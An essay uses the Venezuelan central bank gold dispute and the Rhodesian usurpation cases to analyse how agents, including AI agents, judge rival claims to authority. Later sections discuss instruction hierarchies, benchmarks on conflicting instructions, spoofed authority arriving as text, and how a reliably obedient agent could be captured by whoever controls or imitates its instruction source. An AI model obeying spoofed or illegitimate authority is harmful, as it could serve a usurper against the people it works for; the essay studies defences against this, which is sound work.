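In 2019 two boards claimed to act for the Central Bank of Venezuela. President Nicolás Maduro had appointed the head of one. Juan Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, appointed the other, after he and the Assembly claimed that Maduro had usurped the presidency and that the constitution made Guaidó interim president. Venezuela's highest court declared Guaidó's board void within a week. According to the UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021), the central bank had about $1.95 billion in gold at the Bank of England, and Deutsche Bank held about $120 million more for it under another contract.

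Deutsche Bank and the Bank of England both received conflicting instructions. Deutsche Bank paid its share to receivers appointed by an English court, and the Bank of England asked the court whose instructions to follow.

Under the *one voice principle*, English courts must accept the British government's statement about whom it recognises as a foreign head of state. The foreign secretary had announced in February 2019 that Britain recognised Guaidó, and the UK Supreme Court held that this ruled out treating Maduro as head of state for any purpose. No court in the case made a finding about who controlled Venezuela.

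Britain nevertheless kept its ambassador in Caracas, continued to deal with Maduro's ambassador in London and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative. The Court of Appeal thought in 2020 that Britain might therefore still recognise Maduro as the president in fact. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because judges may not infer recognition from diplomatic dealings. A first-order learner that watched British diplomats would have made the same mistake as the Court of Appeal.

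Maduro's board still had rulings in its favour from Venezuela's highest court. Blackstone Chambers reported that the case went back to a lower court, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal refused to recognise those rulings. Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) explains that the rulings depended on Maduro being president, so an English court that gave effect to them would have contradicted the British government.

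A predictor that relied on effective control would have wrongly expected Maduro's board to get the gold, since even Guaidó's side accepted that Maduro's government had some degree of control in Venezuela. The same approach would have worked better in a more typical case, because British governments since 1980 have usually not announced which foreign governments they recognise, and when they say nothing, English courts look at the facts for themselves.

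The forecaster therefore needed to estimate how likely the foreign secretary was to make a statement. In late January 2019 Britain said it would recognise Guaidó unless Maduro called new elections within eight days. Suppose a forecaster put the chance of a statement recognising Guaidó at 80 per cent, and thought Maduro's appointees had a 90 per cent chance of winning if there was no statement and no chance if there was one. Their overall chance of winning was then 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. It fell close to zero when the foreign secretary made the statement, although the situation in Caracas had not changed.

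In January 2026 American forces captured Maduro, and his deputy Delcy Rodríguez took over. The United States recognised Rodríguez, and her government then replaced most of the lawyers who had represented Venezuela and its state oil company in American courts, as Steptoe's *Crystallex Saga Continues* (2026) reports. But her government couldn't withdraw Venezuela's gold from the Bank of England. Britain's foreign secretary suggested that Britain would continue to withhold recognition, which would probably keep the gold there, according to City AM's *Future of Bank of England’s Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*.

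Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez sube el tono y exige al Banco de Inglaterra devolver* (2026) reports that Britain and Venezuela announced in September that they would appoint ambassadors again. Under the 2021 judgment, a court could not infer from this alone whom Britain recognises. Diario Libre's *Venezuela recibirá a delegado de Reino Unido en los "próximos días"* (2026) reported on 27 November that three government representatives and three from an opposition delegation planned to travel to London to negotiate over the gold. A joint instruction from the two delegations could spare the Bank of England from choosing between rival claimants, but it would not represent everyone, because the opposition leader María Corina Machado is not taking part in the talks.

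### Authority in law and authority in fact

A claimant has *authority in law* if a legal system's own tests give it the power it claims, and *authority in fact* if people act on its decisions. Smith's government had authority in fact over Rhodesia's prisons, but British law gave it no authority to make regulations for them. Britain had authority over the prisons under that law, but not in fact.

Legal authority matters to a forecaster because some people act on it. Bank of England staff follow English courts, so a ruling about Venezuela's presidency determined what happened to the Venezuelan gold held at the Bank, but had no effect on Venezuelan ministries. In Rhodesia, prison staff followed Smith's government. The forecaster therefore has to ask whose cooperation an act needs and which legal system, if any, those people follow.

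People who never chose a side can also have a different legal status in different places. *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"* describes an English court's refusal to recognise a divorce granted by a Rhodesian judge appointed after the declaration of independence, which meant that a person could be divorced in Rhodesia but still married in England.

An agent can represent rival claims to authority by giving v, the probability that people follow a decision, a separate value for each pair of claimant and audience. Suppose that after a disputed election the old board and a new one both claim to run the housing cooperative. The new board orders roof repairs, which require the caretaker to let the builders in and the bank to pay them. The caretaker follows the new board with probability 0.9 and the bank with probability 0.1. If their choices are independent, the repairs go ahead 9 per cent of the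 time. An agent that averaged the two probabilities into a single value of 0.5 would forecast 25 per cent if it treated the choices as independent, and 50 per cent if it assumed that everyone would follow the same board.

For each audience, the values for the two boards need not add up to one, because an audience may follow neither board, as when the bank freezes the account. New evidence also affects audiences differently. If a court rules for the new board, the bank will probably switch at once, while the caretaker may care more about which board pays his wages.

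### Claims that arrive as text

A caretaker can often recognize who is giving him an order by face or voice, but an AI agent that runs on a language model receives its developer's rules, a customer's request and the contents of a web page all as text. The words "the board has decided" are weak evidence that it has, so the agent has to consider where the text came from.

AI developers have published rankings of whose instructions take priority. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rank OpenAI's root rules first, then system instructions, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, and then users' requests. Instructions inside a quoted document or a tool's output have no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that deploy Claude, then to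 users, though the order is not strict. Claude should treat instructions in documents and search results as information, and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's document also limits what any of these sources may ask for. Claude must not help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate societal, military or economic control, even at Anthropic's request. It should judge legitimacy by considering whether people are gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's document is less specific about seizures of power, but it rules out using OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

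Models do not always follow such rankings. *IHEval* (2025), by Zhihan Zhang and colleagues, contains 3,538 examples in which instructions of different rank either agree or conflict. Every model did much worse on the conflicts, and the best open model resolved only 48 per cent of them correctly. *IH-Challenge* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, reported that additional training raised GPT-5 mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. But in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), which uses up to 12 ranks, leading models scored only about 40 per cent.

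These benchmarks define the correct ranking in advance and test whether a model applies it. The Bank of England had a harder problem because the dispute was about who the authorised signatory was.

### Whether a better model is easier to capture

An agent that knows exactly whose orders count may be very useful to whoever gives those orders or can imitate the person who does. If a thousand agents reliably obey one source, anyone who controls that source controls them all, without having to deal with each one as they would if the agents were confused about whom to obey. Smith's government depended on many judges and officials, each of whom could refuse, as Fieldsend eventually did, whereas copies of a single AI model might all make the same decision.

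An agent that predicts people will obey a usurper can still refuse to obey. An accurate model of who has authority in practice might even help it resist, by showing which officials are also likely to refuse.

The objection has more force against an agent that uses its forecasts to decide what to do. A normatively competent agent adjusts to the norms its group enforces, so it may end up serving a usurper who takes over enforcement. Removing the authority model would not prevent this, because a first-order learner also adjusts to whoever punishes, and it cannot tell a court from a gang if both punish the same conduct. How easily an agent can be captured depends mainly on what it will do for a source whose authority it recognises, so the remedies have to limit that.

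An agent can check the procedure behind a claim to authority as well as the claimant's identity. Suppose 2 per cent of the messages that tell a retailer's purchasing agent to take orders from a new manager are false. The agent checks each message with the head office through a separate channel, which confirms 95 per cent of the genuine changes and 2 per cent of the false ones. A confirmed message has only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being false. This assumes that the sender of a false message does not also control the second channel. The check also offers little protection against a real head office that follows its procedures and orders something terrible.

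The agent can also look for corroboration in what others do, much as a newcomer learns from peers which institution to ignore. If the retailer's staff and suppliers still take orders from the old manager, the announcement may be false, or the staff may be resisting a genuine change. Either is a reason to wait. Corroboration is less useful once a usurper has succeeded, because people may carry on working for reasons other than support. After Rhodesia declared independence, its officials went on much as before, and the Privy Council could not tell how far they were supporting Smith and how far obeying the governor's instruction to carry on. The behaviour of other AI agents is even weaker evidence if they are copies that have read the same message.

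An agent can apply limits that no source of authority can lift without knowing which claimant is legitimate. Courts took a similar approach after the American Civil War, when they generally upheld marriages, property transfers and other everyday acts under the rebel states' governments, but not acts that furthered the rebellion. An agent with two rival managers could likewise keep paying wages and ordering food, but refuse to delete records or give either manager control over the other's accounts. A false claimant would then gain less from deceiving the agent.

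Such limits have to be fairly specific. Lord Pearce's test in the Rhodesian case protected citizens' rights and excluded direct help to the usurpers, but he thought it allowed Smith's government to keep Madzimbamuto in prison without trial. A flat ban on detention without trial would have freed him, but it would also have prevented the lawful government from detaining him in the first place, which the old constitution allowed in an emergency. Whoever writes the limits also has power over the agent, so someone could still capture the agent by controlling what the limits say.

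When an agent can't tell which claimant is right and the act would be hard to undo, it can keep the assets safe and ask a court, as the two banks did. That protects the rightful claimant, but no one can use the assets in the meantime. The gold has been out of Venezuela's reach since 2019, and the country's negotiators want to use it to help victims of the earthquakes of June 2026. An agent that schedules nurses for a hospital couldn't wait even overnight, so it would need standing instructions for keeping the wards staffed while two managers argued over who was in charge.
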